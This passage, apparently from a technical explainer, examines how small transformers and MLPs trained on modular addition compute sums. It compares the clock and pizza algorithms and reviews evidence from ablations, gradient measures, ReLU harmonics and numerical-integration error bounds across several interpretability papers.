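The same network trained from four other random starting points gave similar results with different frequencies. One used k = 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. In all four, cos w_k(a + b) or sin w_k(a + b) explained between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variance in each total read from the neurons. Deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting all the others cut it from about 2 · 10⁻⁷ to about 6 · 10⁻⁸.

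Nanda and colleagues then varied the amount of training data, the number of layers, the modulus and the method of regularisation. In some networks they replaced weight decay with dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training. The fit between the logits and the sum of cosines varied considerably:

| Networks | Number | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| p = 113, trained on 40% to 90% of pairs | 6 | 63.9% to 99.0% |
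| Two layers | 5 | 84.0% to 91.8% |
| p = 53 | 5 | 88.5% to 98.2% |
| p = 109 | 5 | 95.2% to 98.5% |
| Dropout, 50% of neurons | 3 | 86.1% to 89.4% |
| Dropout, 20% of neurons | 3 | 71.3% to 74.2% |

Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network they trained with weight decay that generalised used some variation of the clock algorithm. The fits for p = 109 support this conclusion well, but the 63.9% fit is harder to reconcile with it. That fit came from a network trained on 80% of the pairs, with two key frequencies and a test accuracy above 99.95%, and the paper doesn't explain why it is so poor.

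The variance that the formula can't explain may come from the network adding the same amount to all 113 logits for a given pair, which has no effect on the probabilities. Varma and colleagues similarly note that only the differences between logits affect the loss. The published figures don't show whether the network shifted the logits this way or was partly doing something else.

The averages also hide some poor fits within the networks. In the one trained on 40% of the pairs, the cosines and sines of w_k(a + b) explained an average of 83.3% of the variance in the eight neuron totals, with a standard deviation of 26.1 percentage points. Since no fit can exceed 100%, at least one total must have fitted far worse than the average.

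In the dropout networks, neither the embeddings nor the unembedding weights were concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks needed more training and that dropout forces a network to store things redundantly. They report a detailed analysis of heads and neurons only for the main network, so the evidence from the other networks is mostly about the form of the logits and of the totals that W_L reads from the neurons.

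### What the neurons do with their inputs

Even in the main network, 79 neurons fell short of the 85% threshold. Nanda and colleagues left these neurons' activations unchanged when they replaced those of the other 433, so that test can't show how much the 79 contribute to the output. The stricter test, which kept only the a + b terms in the neuron activations, suggests that the network doesn't need anything else these neurons compute. But that test has the weakness described above, because its substitute activations already contain the sum.

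Nanda's first write-up of the project, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, claims to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but in a later review on the same page he writes that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand". *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* says earlier work had not settled exactly how a trained network uses its Fourier features to add, and offers an answer for a network without attention.

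The largest gap in this evidence concerns the ReLU function. A degree-2 polynomial describes a neuron's output, but the neuron computes that output by applying ReLU to a weighted sum, not by multiplying sines and cosines. Every change in the ablation table acts after this step, on the neuron activations or the logits, so two networks with the same activations and output weights would get identical results even if they computed the activations differently.

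## Can a network with the same circles reach the sum by another route?

Yes, some trained networks seem to. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers much like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, and found that some of them place numbers on circles but don't add the angles directly. Instead, they average the two inputs' points and work out the answer from the direction of the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm. Its scores are similar enough to the clock algorithm's that some of the obvious tests don't distinguish the two.

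### Reading the sum from the midpoint

Let α = w_k a and β = w_k b be the angles of the two points. Averaging their coordinates gives

½ (cos α + cos β) = cos((α − β)/2) · cos((α + β)/2)

½ (sin α + sin β) = cos((α − β)/2) · sin((α + β)/2).

The midpoint therefore lies on the line through the centre at angle (α + β)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)|. Averaging is linear, so this step needs no multiplication.

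The angle of that line is half the sum of the two angles, so one answer can correspond to two opposite directions. Modulo 7, for example, the ordinary sums 2 and 9 are the same answer, but at k = 1 their angles differ by a full turn, so their half-angles differ by half a turn. The midpoints for any one answer all lie on a single line through the centre, but they can be on either side of the centre. If we assign each position inside the circle to the nearest of these lines, the disc divides into 2p equal wedges, or pizza slices, two for each answer.

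Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, because twice half a turn is a full turn. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Place a and b on the circle, as in the clock algorithm.
2. Average the two points.
3. Double the angle of the midpoint and keep its distance from the centre. The new point is at angle w_k(a + b), and its distance from the centre is |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|.
4. Give each possible answer c the score |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos w_k(a + b − c).
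5. Add up the scores over several frequencies.

The score in step 4 is the clock score multiplied by |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, the pizza factor. This factor depends only on how far apart a and b are on the circle.

Step 3 is the only non-linear step, and a network can carry it out approximately with absolute values. Write the midpoint as (r cos t, r sin t), where r = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) and t = w_k(a + b)/2. Zhong and colleagues use the approximation

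|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. If we multiply both sides by |r|, the left side becomes the absolute value of the midpoint's first coordinate minus the absolute value of its second, and the right side becomes |r| cos 2t, the first coordinate that step 3 needs. Turning the axes by 45° and repeating the calculation gives the other coordinate, |r| sin 2t.

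A pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so eight neurons per circle would be enough. Trained networks use more. In one network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons doubling the angle for a single circle.

The pizza factor comes from adding the two embeddings, not from this particular approximation. Zhong and colleagues prove that any linear combination of cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β that treats a and b alike equals cos((α − β)/2) times a function of α + β. So if a network adds the embeddings before its neurons, each neuron's input from that circle shrinks as the two points approach opposite positions. Zhong and colleagues therefore identify the pizza algorithm by how the logits depend on a − b, not by a particular arrangement of neurons.

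### Two sums with the same answer

The earlier example with p = 7 shows the difference. Both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 9, which is 2 modulo 7, so the clock algorithm gives them identical scores. At k = 1, the points for 5 and 4 are neighbours, and their midpoint, (−0.562, −0.704), is 0.901 from the centre. The points for 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint, (−0.139, −0.174), is only 0.223 from the centre. Both midpoints are at an angle of 231.4°. Doubling this gives 462.9°, the same direction as 102.9°, which is the angle of the number 2.

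The sum 0 + 2 has the same answer, but its midpoint is on the other side of the centre, at 51.4°. Doubling that angle also gives 102.9°.

The pizza algorithm thus finds the right answer for all three sums, but with different margins. The table shows the margin between the right answer and its best rival as more frequencies are added:

| Sum | Factor, k = 1 | Factor, k = 2 | Factor, k = 3 | Margin, k = 1 | Margin, k = 1 and 2 | Margin, k = 1, 2 and 3 |
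|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4, pizza | 0.901 | 0.623 | 0.223 | 0.339 | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| 6 + 3, pizza | 0.223 | 0.901 | 0.623 | 0.084 | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| Either, clock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.377 | 1.60 | 3.50 |

At k = 1, the margin for 6 + 3 is only a quarter of the margin for 5 + 4. At k = 2, the numbers 6 and 3 are close together on the circle, so their factor rises to 0.901. With all three frequencies, the two sums have equal margins, but these are less than half the clock algorithm's margin, so a pizza network needs larger weights to reach the same confidence.

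### What happens to opposite points

If two points are exactly opposite, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. On a twelve-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have this midpoint, so it can't be used to tell the answer 8 from the answer 10. With an odd modulus no two points are exactly opposite, but some come close. At p = 59, the smallest pizza factor on any circle is about 0.027.

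One remedy is to use several circles, as in the table. Each circle has a different step between consecutive numbers, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues also found what they call accompanying pizzas. If a network has a circle at frequency k, the accompanying circle has frequency 2k. All angles there are twice as large, so points that are opposite on the first circle coincide on the accompanying one. By the same formula as before, the midpoint on the accompanying circle is

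cos w_k(a − b) · (cos w_k(a + b), sin w_k(a + b)).

Its coordinates already contain the full angle w_k(a + b), so there is no need to double anything. The network compares this point with the point for c on the original circle and reverses the sign, which gives the score

−cos w_k(a − b) · cos w_k(a + b − c).

When a and b are opposite on the original circle, cos w_k(a − b) is −1 and the right answer scores 1. When they are equal, the right answer scores −1. The accompanying circle therefore helps where the pizza score is weakest and hurts where that score is strongest.

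We can also write the accompanying score as −½ cos(2w_k a − w_k c) − ½ cos(2w_k b − w_k c), which is a term in a plus a term in b. As shown earlier, scores of this form can't solve modular addition by themselves, but they can correct another set of scores.

With an even modulus, this correction can break ties that extra pizza circles can't. For 1 + 7 on a twelve-hour clock, the pizza factor is 0 at every odd frequency, and every even frequency gives 8 and 2 the same score. Pizza scores alone therefore leave 8 and 2 tied, however many circles the network uses. The accompanying score for k = 1 breaks the tie in favour of 8.

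### Testing two trained networks

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers in detail, both with p = 59 and trained on 80% of the addition table. Each has 512 ReLU neurons and four attention heads, and gives its answer at the second number instead of at an equals sign. Model A has uniform attention, with every weight fixed at 1, so its heads just add the vectors for a and b. Model B has ordinary learned attention. Both models' embeddings form circles, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that Model A uses the pizza algorithm and Model B the clock algorithm.

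Zhong and colleagues compared the models using two measures. One of them, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly the logits respond to the same small change in the embedding of a or of b. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is the list of rates at which the logit changes with each entry of the embedding. They computed the gradients for a and b, took the cosine of the angle between them, and averaged this over 100 random choices of a, b and c. A network whose neurons receive only the sum of the two embeddings would score 100%. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

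Model B's low score shows that it doesn't simply add the embeddings, but the score is still higher than the clock formula predicts. In the clock formula at one frequency, the gradients for a's point and b's point are unit vectors at angles w_k(c − b) and w_k(c − a). The cosine of the angle between them is cos w_k(a − b), which averages 0 over all pairs. A network that computed exactly this formula would therefore score about 0%, and Model B's score is roughly a third of the way from 0% to perfect symmetry.

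The other measure, distance irrelevance, is based on the logit of the right answer. Zhong and colleagues computed this logit's standard deviation over all pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged the results over all the differences, and divided by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. In an ideal pizza network, this logit depends only on the difference, so the measure would be 0. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. If the standard deviation is about the same at every difference, a − b accounts for roughly 97% of the variance in this logit in Model A and 28% in Model B.

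Low distance irrelevance is good evidence for the pizza algorithm, but a high value is weaker evidence for the clock algorithm. An ideal clock network would give the right answer the same logit for every pair, which would make the measure 0 divided by 0. A high value therefore reflects imperfections that have little to do with a − b. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks without attention, which place the two embeddings side by side and pass them straight to ReLU neurons, and these generally had very high values.

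Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of a pizza network, and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out the clock algorithm. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) recomputed both measures on many networks and found that neither always separates networks with uniform attention from those with learned attention. This was part of their wider argument that trained networks don't use the clock algorithm at all.

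### Keeping one circle at a time

To see what each circle contributes, Zhong and colleagues kept only two principal components of the embeddings, which usually form one circle, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They call this circle isolation.

With one circle left, Model A's overall accuracy was 32.8%. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza algorithm predicts for pairs that are nearly opposite on the circle. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b, but the logit of its right answer varied with a + b, which neither formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues suspect that Model B adds the angles almost without noise, but that the final scoring becomes inaccurate without the other circles.

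Three circles were enough for Model B to get every sum right. The paper gives two accuracies for Model A's three main circles, 91.4% in the main text and 99.7% in a footnote and an appendix, and doesn't explain the difference. Model A also has an accompanying circle for each main circle, and with all six it gets every sum right. With only the accompanying circles, its accuracy is 16.7%. When one accompanying circle is isolated, the accompanying score explains between 97.2% and 97.7% of the variance in the logits, so the network seems to use these circles as described above.

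If the 99.7% figure is right, the accompanying circles matter little to the finished network's accuracy. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles matter more early in training and that weight decay later shrinks them. In another network with uniform attention, deleting one such circle after 600 passes through the training data lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

Zhong and colleagues also fitted the clock and pizza formulas to all 205,379 of Model A's logits, with one of its main circles isolated each time:

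| Frequency | Variance explained by clock formula | Variance explained by pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The pizza formula clearly fits better, but the clock formula also explains three quarters of the variance in a network that, on this evidence, doesn't use the clock algorithm.

### How well the wrong formula can fit

We can calculate how well the clock formula should fit a perfect pizza network. If f is the pizza factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| and g is cos w_k(a + b − c), the network's logits are f · g and the clock formula is s · g for some constant s.

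For any pair of inputs, g averages 0 over the p possible answers and g² averages ½. The variance of the logits is therefore half the mean of f², and the mean squared error of the clock formula is half the mean of (f − s)². The best choice of s is the mean of f. The fraction of variance explained is then

(mean of f)² / (mean of f²) = (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

Here 2/π is the average of |cos x| over a full turn (the exact value for p = 59 is almost identical), and ½ is the average of cos² x. Using several frequencies gives the same result because waves of different frequencies are orthogonal.

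The clock formula therefore explains about 81% of the variance in the logits of a network that follows the pizza formula perfectly. Zhong and colleagues rescaled the logits and the formula to have the same variance before comparing them, instead of choosing the best value of s. Their method gives 80% for such a network, not far above the 75% they found for Model A.

Among the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, the fit between the logits and the clock formula was as low as 63.9%. The same formula fits a perfect pizza network better, at 81%, so a fit of 63.9% is no reason to prefer the clock algorithm. The 95% fit in their main network looks more informative, but the logits of a network with uniform attention can fit the formula even better.

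Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied such a network, again with p = 59, in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They fitted both formulas to its full logits, and the clock formula explained 98% of the variance, while the pizza formula explained only 86%. The network has no learned attention, so attention can't be why the clock formula fits better.

The explanation is the accompanying circles. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons respond mainly to one frequency k and more weakly to 2k, and that the weaker response adds a multiple of the accompanying score to the logits. Writing θ for w_k(a − b), the combined score is cos w_k(a + b − c) multiplied by

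|cos(θ/2)| − λ cos θ,

where λ is the relative strength of the accompanying score. When λ = 0, this is the pizza factor, which ranges from 0 to 1. When λ is about 0.42, it stays between 0.42 and 0.72, so the logits depend much less on the distance between a and b. The clock formula then explains about 99% of the variance and the pizza formula about 82%, close to what Yip and colleagues measured.

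They also separated the two parts of ReLU, which equals half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. When they counted only the absolute values' contribution to the logits, the figures reversed, with 99% for the pizza formula and 85% for the clock formula. We should expect this if the absolute values carry the pizza score and the linear part carries the accompanying score, which needs no non-linearity.

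The results for Model A are compatible with this. Zhong and colleagues fitted the formulas with one circle isolated, which removes the accompanying circle and its correction. Their networks also had much stronger weight decay, 2 instead of 0.01. If the conjecture about weight decay is right, the accompanying circles would be weaker in Model A than in the network that Yip and colleagues studied, though nobody has compared the two settings directly. The pattern also appeared across 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained from different starting points, where about 84% of neurons had their second-strongest response at twice their main frequency.

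So a network whose attention only adds the embeddings can still fit the clock formula at 98%. But this explanation doesn't work well for Nanda and colleagues' main network. Its key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The accompanying circles would have twice these frequencies, which with p = 113 gives 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9 (a frequency k is equivalent to 113 − k). The embeddings contain only one frequency besides the five key ones, so they can include at most one accompanying circle. The high fit therefore counts against a pure pizza algorithm in that network, though it doesn't settle how the network combines the two numbers.

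### From pizza to clock as attention increases

Zhong and colleagues trained networks intermediate between Models A and B to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. They defined an attention rate from 0, where every attention weight is 1, to 1, where the network uses its learned weights unchanged. At an attention rate of 0.3, each weight is 0.3 times the learned weight plus 0.7.

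In one-layer networks of width 128 (the length of the embedding vectors), a low attention rate usually led to pizza-like scores on both measures and a high rate to clock-like scores. The transition was fairly sharp. Across widths from 32 to 512, the attention rate at which it occurred increased almost linearly with width.

Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the relative strength of attention and the linear layers. Widening the network makes its linear layers more capable, but each attention weight is still a single number, so greater width should favour the pizza algorithm. This explanation fits the trend, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

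The attention rate doesn't fully determine which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 with ordinary attention, and after several attempts got one that was a pizza network by their definition, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. They also suggest that a network near the boundary could use some circles for one algorithm and some for the other. The transition appeared again when they replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function, when they gave the two numbers separate embeddings, and when they added an equals sign to the input.

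These labels depend on thresholds. Zhong and colleagues classified networks by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. Elsewhere they describe distance irrelevance up to 0.4 as typical of the pizza algorithm and higher values as typical of the clock algorithm. The sweep shows clearly that attention changes networks' scores on these measures. For the reasons given above, it is weaker evidence that every network on the clock side multiplies sines and cosines.

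### Networks without clear circles

The plots of this transition include only networks with 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs and clearly circular embeddings. The circularity requirement excluded most networks. It was met by 34.31% of networks with one layer, 9.95% with two, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four.

Zhong and colleagues call the remaining networks non-circular. In one of them, the first principal component of the embeddings formed nearly a straight line once the researchers put the numbers in a suitable order. In another, the first three components traced a looping curve. They left detailed analysis of these networks to future work, but some of those with low attention rates still showed the symmetric gradients and the dependence on a − b typical of the pizza algorithm.

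A network can have circles and still fail the test for them. Zhong and colleagues took the first four principal components of the embeddings, measured how much of each one a single frequency could account for, and required an average of at least 99.5%. But principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance, and these may mix frequencies. If the embeddings contain two perfect circles of equal size, a component that mixes a wave from each in equal amounts would score only 50%. Even if each component contains only one frequency, plotting a wave from one circle against a wave from the other produces a looping curve instead of a circle.

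For example, *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) compared the two methods on a modular-addition network and found that the Fourier transform showed the circles more clearly, while the principal components only loosely approximated them. McCracken and colleagues used the same transformer designs as Zhong and colleagues, with one to four layers, and report that single-frequency waves describe the neurons well across random seeds and depths. Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues excluded may therefore have circles, in which case the 34% figure would understate how common circles are.

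## How do ReLU neurons do the work of a multiplication?

Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of their transformer's neurons, but not how ReLU turns one into the other. Zhong and colleagues left a similar gap, because they only ran every pair of numbers through their networks to check that the neurons double the angle. Yip and colleagues object that this check explains nothing about how the layer works, since anyone could run it on any layer without understanding it. They set out to explain the layer from its weights.

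### What ReLU adds to a cosine

Yip and colleagues studied transformers with an attention rate of 0, in which each neuron receives the sum of the two embeddings. Their main network has p = 59 and four key frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. A single frequency accounts for nearly all of a typical neuron's pre-activation, which is therefore close to a multiple of

½ cos(w_k a + φ) + ½ cos(w_k b + φ) = r · cos(s + φ).

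Here s = w_k(a + b)/2 is half the summed angle, and r = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) depends only on the distance between a and b. Each neuron has its own fixed phase shift φ, which is the same for a and b because the network treats the two embeddings alike.

The pre-activation contains only half the angle that the network needs. ReLU supplies the doubling, because cutting off the negative half of a cosine leaves a shape that is no longer a single wave:

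ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + ½ cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x − (2/15π) cos 4x + …

The waves at multiples of the original frequency are called harmonics. The second harmonic, cos 2x, has a coefficient of 2/(3π), or about 0.21. When x = s + φ, this harmonic is cos(w_k(a + b) + 2φ), which contains the full angle of the sum.

If r is negative, the cosine entering ReLU is upside down, which reverses the sign of the ½ cos x term and leaves the rest of the series unchanged. The second harmonic is therefore the same whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on, as the pizza algorithm requires.

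The neuron's activation still contains the constant, the half-angle wave and the higher harmonics. To remove them, the network relies on its output weights. A neuron with input phase φ adds to the logit of answer c with a weight proportional to cos(w_k c + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase. Multiplying this weight by the second harmonic gives

cos(2s + 2φ) · cos(w_k c + 2φ) = ½ cos w_k(a + b − c) + ½ cos(w_k(a + b + c) + 4φ).

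The term ½ cos w_k(a + b − c) doesn't contain φ, so every neuron at this frequency contributes it with the same sign. All the other terms, including those from the constant and the other harmonics, contain a multiple of φ. If the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, these terms cancel when the network adds up the neurons' contributions.

### Rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues describe this sum as numerical integration. With infinitely many neurons and evenly spread phases, it would become an integral over φ from −π to π:

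∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos w_k(a + b − c).

A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the area under this curve with rectangles, one per neuron. Each rectangle's height is the neuron's activation times its output weight for c, both scaled to a standard size, and its width reflects how large the neuron's weights are overall.

We can try this on 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1 and twelve equally weighted neurons whose phases are 30° apart. The half-angle s is 231.4°, and the right answer is c = 2. Leaving out the common factor r, six of the neurons have positive activations:

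| Phase φ | Activation | Output weight for 2 | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.365 | −0.733 | −0.268 |
| 90° | 0.782 | 0.223 | 0.174 |
| 120° | 0.989 | 0.956 | 0.945 |
| 150° | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.682 |
| 180° | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.139 |
| 210° | 0.149 | −0.956 | −0.142 |

The heights add up to 1.252. Each rectangle is π/6 wide, so the total area is 0.656, close to the exact value of 2/3. The scores of the other six answers are also within 0.015 of their exact values.

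For 0 + 2, which has the same answer, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, so the other six neurons are active. Their phases differ from those in the table by 180°. Doubling the phases makes that difference a full turn, so the total is again 0.656.

### Evidence from trained networks

This account leads to several predictions about the weights. For most neurons in the main network, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activations, and a single frequency explains more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. The two frequencies almost always match. Among neurons with frequency k = 12, a linear fit between output phase and twice the input phase has an R² (the fraction of variance explained) above 0.99.

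The evidence that the phases are evenly spread is weaker. At k = 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The gaps between points scattered at random round a circle would also have a standard deviation close to their mean, so the phases cover the whole circle but are not evenly spaced.

But random spacing can't explain how accurate the sum is. The average gap implies about 116 neurons at this frequency. I estimate that with random phases and equal weights, the sum of that many rectangles would typically be wrong by about 30% of the integral's average size. Yip and colleagues measured errors of only 3% to 5%. So training must have coordinated the phases and weights, perhaps by giving larger weights to neurons next to wide gaps.

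They repeated the analysis on 150 more transformers trained from different random starting points. Of the 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. In 78 of the 100 matching networks, the relation between the phases had an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. The integration errors were small in 82% of cases, where each case is one key frequency in one network. They calculated these errors only for the 100 matching networks, so the results provide little evidence about the other 51.

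*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports the same doubling of phases in a network with p = 23 and no attention. Within a frequency group, the sines and cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ all averaged close to zero. These are the multiples of φ in the largest unwanted terms above.

The same paper also describes a more direct test, in which the researchers replaced ReLU with another function after training and left the weights alone. If the network needs only a second harmonic, any function that produces one with the right sign should work. Squaring does, because cos² x = ½ + ½ cos 2x. Cubing doesn't, because cos³ x contains only cos x and cos 3x. The results were as predicted:

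| Function replacing ReLU | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Absolute value | 100% |
| x² | 100% |
| x⁴ | 100% |
| x (no change to the input) | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.6% |

Guessing would get about 4.3%. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in networks trained with different activation functions from the start. The networks generalised well with ReLU or squaring at suitable levels of weight decay, but poorly with tanh, an S-shaped function that also produces no second harmonic from a cosine.

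### A bound that doesn't require running every input

Yip and colleagues judge an explanation partly by how much work it saves in checking the network, an idea from research on compact proofs. Running all 3,481 pairs through 512 neurons means computing about 1.8 million activations. If the integral describes what the layer does, a calculation that grows only in proportion to the number of neurons should be enough to bound the error for every pair at once.

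ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to zero, so a relative error for it would be meaningless, and the error bound uses only the absolute value. The curve to integrate is |cos(s + φ)| · cos(w_k c + 2φ), whose slope is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve therefore differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these differences over all the rectangles gives an upper limit on the total error for any input. A further term allows for output phases that aren't exactly twice the input phases.

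The table compares this bound with the error they measured by running every input. Both are fractions of the average size of the exact integral:

| Key frequency | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Yip and colleagues count any bound below 1 as informative, because always predicting an output of zero would have an error of 1. All four bounds are below 1, but they are more than ten times larger than the real errors. This is because the calculation adds up the largest possible error in each rectangle, while in the network overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently, and they say they don't completely understand how the network does the integration. They haven't explained the coordination of phases and weights that makes the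 real errors so small.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that the network gets every sum right. It leaves out the x/2 half of ReLU, the neurons' constant terms and the path around the neurons. Yip and colleagues list a bound on the complete logits as future work.

### Why a pizza network's logits can look like the clock's

The integral doesn't remove the factor |r|, so the neurons' combined score is still the pizza score, which is the clock score multiplied by |r|. The accompanying circles offset this factor, and harmonics show how. Writing θ for w_k(a − b), the pizza factor is

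|cos(θ/2)| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos θ − (4/15π) cos 2θ + …

The constant 2/π gives a clock score. The next term gives a multiple of

cos θ · cos w_k(a + b − c) = ½ cos w_k(2a − c) + ½ cos w_k(2b − c).

These two waves peak at the answers 2a and 2b, so a pizza network tends to give extra score to the double of each input. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the doubles are 3 and 1. With all three frequencies, each scores 0.22, the highest after the right answer's 1.75. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves that unwanted peaks also appear at 2a and 2b in an idealised network with squaring neurons and all frequencies present.

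Yip and colleagues found that the accompanying wave, at frequency 2k, has a phase close to 2φ + π in most neurons. The x/2 term of ReLU passes this wave on without changing its shape. The wave's phase and the output weights' phase both change with 2φ, so the wave's contribution does not cancel when the network adds up the neurons. The extra half turn, π, reverses the wave's sign, so it lowers the unwanted peaks at 2a and 2b.

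The cos θ term disappears if this correction is 4/(3π) times as strong as the pizza score, or about 0.42, the value used earlier. A researcher who tested only the logits could then mistake the network for a clock.

### Different phases for the two numbers

A network with separate input weights for a and b can give them different phases, φ₁ and φ₂. A neuron's pre-activation is then

cos(w_k a + φ₁) + cos(w_k b + φ₂) = 2 cos(½(w_k(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)) · cos(½(w_k(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂)).

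A neuron is "simple" if its pre-activation is the sum of one cosine in a and one cosine in b at the same frequency. The phases of the two cosines, φ₁ and φ₂, can differ. *Interpreting modular addition in MLPs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a network could add using simple ReLU neurons if each neuron's output phase were φ₁ + φ₂.

The factor containing a + b works as before, with ReLU doubling its angle. But the factor containing a − b now also depends on φ₁ − φ₂, which varies between neurons. A pair of numbers that gives one neuron almost no input can give another neuron a large one. If φ₁ and φ₂ are independent and evenly spread, the size of the cosine in this factor averages 2/π over the neurons, whatever a and b are. A neuron's average contribution to the logit of c is therefore

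2 · (2/π) · (2/3π) · ½ · cos w_k(a + b − c) = (4/3π²) cos w_k(a + b − c).

This is the clock score, and it does not depend on a − b. Each neuron only adds two waves and applies ReLU, so the network produces the clock's output without explicitly multiplying the two numbers' sines and cosines.

Wang and colleagues assume an odd prime p and independent, uniformly random phases. They prove that, for any pair of inputs, the probability that such a network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

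The proof doesn't explain why networks of ordinary size succeed. It has to cover the case where all neurons share one frequency, which leaves a tiny margin between neighbouring answers. For p = 113, it guarantees nothing with fewer than about nine billion neurons. Even if the neurons were divided equally among all 56 frequencies, the same argument would require about 21,000, while Wang and colleagues trained networks with 2,000. In those networks, the output phases matched φ₁ + φ₂ after training, as the construction requires, but this doesn't show that φ₁ and φ₂ are independent of each other.

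### Neurons that square their input

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, had already given formulas for weights of this kind, in a network whose neurons square their input. With α = w_k a + φ₁ and β = w_k b + φ₂, a neuron's activation is

(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½ cos 2α + ½ cos 2β + cos(α + β) + cos(α − β).

Multiplying this by the output weight, cos(w_k c + φ₁ + φ₂), gives nine waves. Only ½ cos w_k(a + b − c) does not depend on the phases. The other eight approximately cancel if the phases are random, and they cancel more completely as the network gets wider. Adding up all the frequencies then gives a peak at the right answer.

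Here the neurons really do multiply, because they square a sum. Squaring also creates no harmonics above the second, while ReLU creates an infinite series of smaller ones that must also cancel. Gromov found numerically, but did not prove, that the same weights work with ReLU in a wider network. Wang and colleagues' proof covers the ReLU case.

A theorem by Morwani and colleagues also gives a reason to expect these weights in networks with squaring neurons. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates it for networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. If such a network has the largest possible margin for weights of a given size, by a particular measure of size, then each neuron uses one frequency and has an output phase of φ₁ + φ₂, and the network as a whole uses every frequency.

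Yip and colleagues are a little harsh in saying that Gromov showed only that trained networks' weights are roughly single waves, not that the networks follow his formulas. Gromov also plotted φ₁ + φ₂ minus the output phase for trained networks and found values clustered around zero. He also found that trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than his formulas needed with random phases, which he attributed to training adjusting the phases to cancel better.

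As the comparison with squaring suggests, a degree-2 polynomial closely fits the output of a neuron that just adds two cosines and applies ReLU. It explains about 99% of the variance in ReLU(cos α + cos β) when α and β take all values equally often. Nanda and colleagues fitted degree-2 polynomials to the original transformer's neurons and set 85% as the threshold for a good fit, which this simple neuron would easily pass. So the products in their polynomials, which looked like signs of multiplication, could come from neurons that only add and apply ReLU.

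The best-fitting polynomial also contains cos(α + β) and cos(α − β) in equal amounts, so the neuron is equally suited to addition and subtraction. With output phases of φ₁ − φ₂ instead of φ₁ + φ₂, the same neurons would compute a − b. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports that the first-layer neurons were simple in every network it examined, across a range of architectures.

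## Do trained networks ever use the clock algorithm?

Two papers from 2025 argue that trained networks don't use the clock algorithm, at least at the step where it differs most from the pizza algorithm. McCracken and colleagues found that the input to a first-layer neuron is close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, concluded that the clock is plausible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their conclusion covers transformers with ordinary learned attention, including the network that Zhong and colleagues published as their example of a clock.

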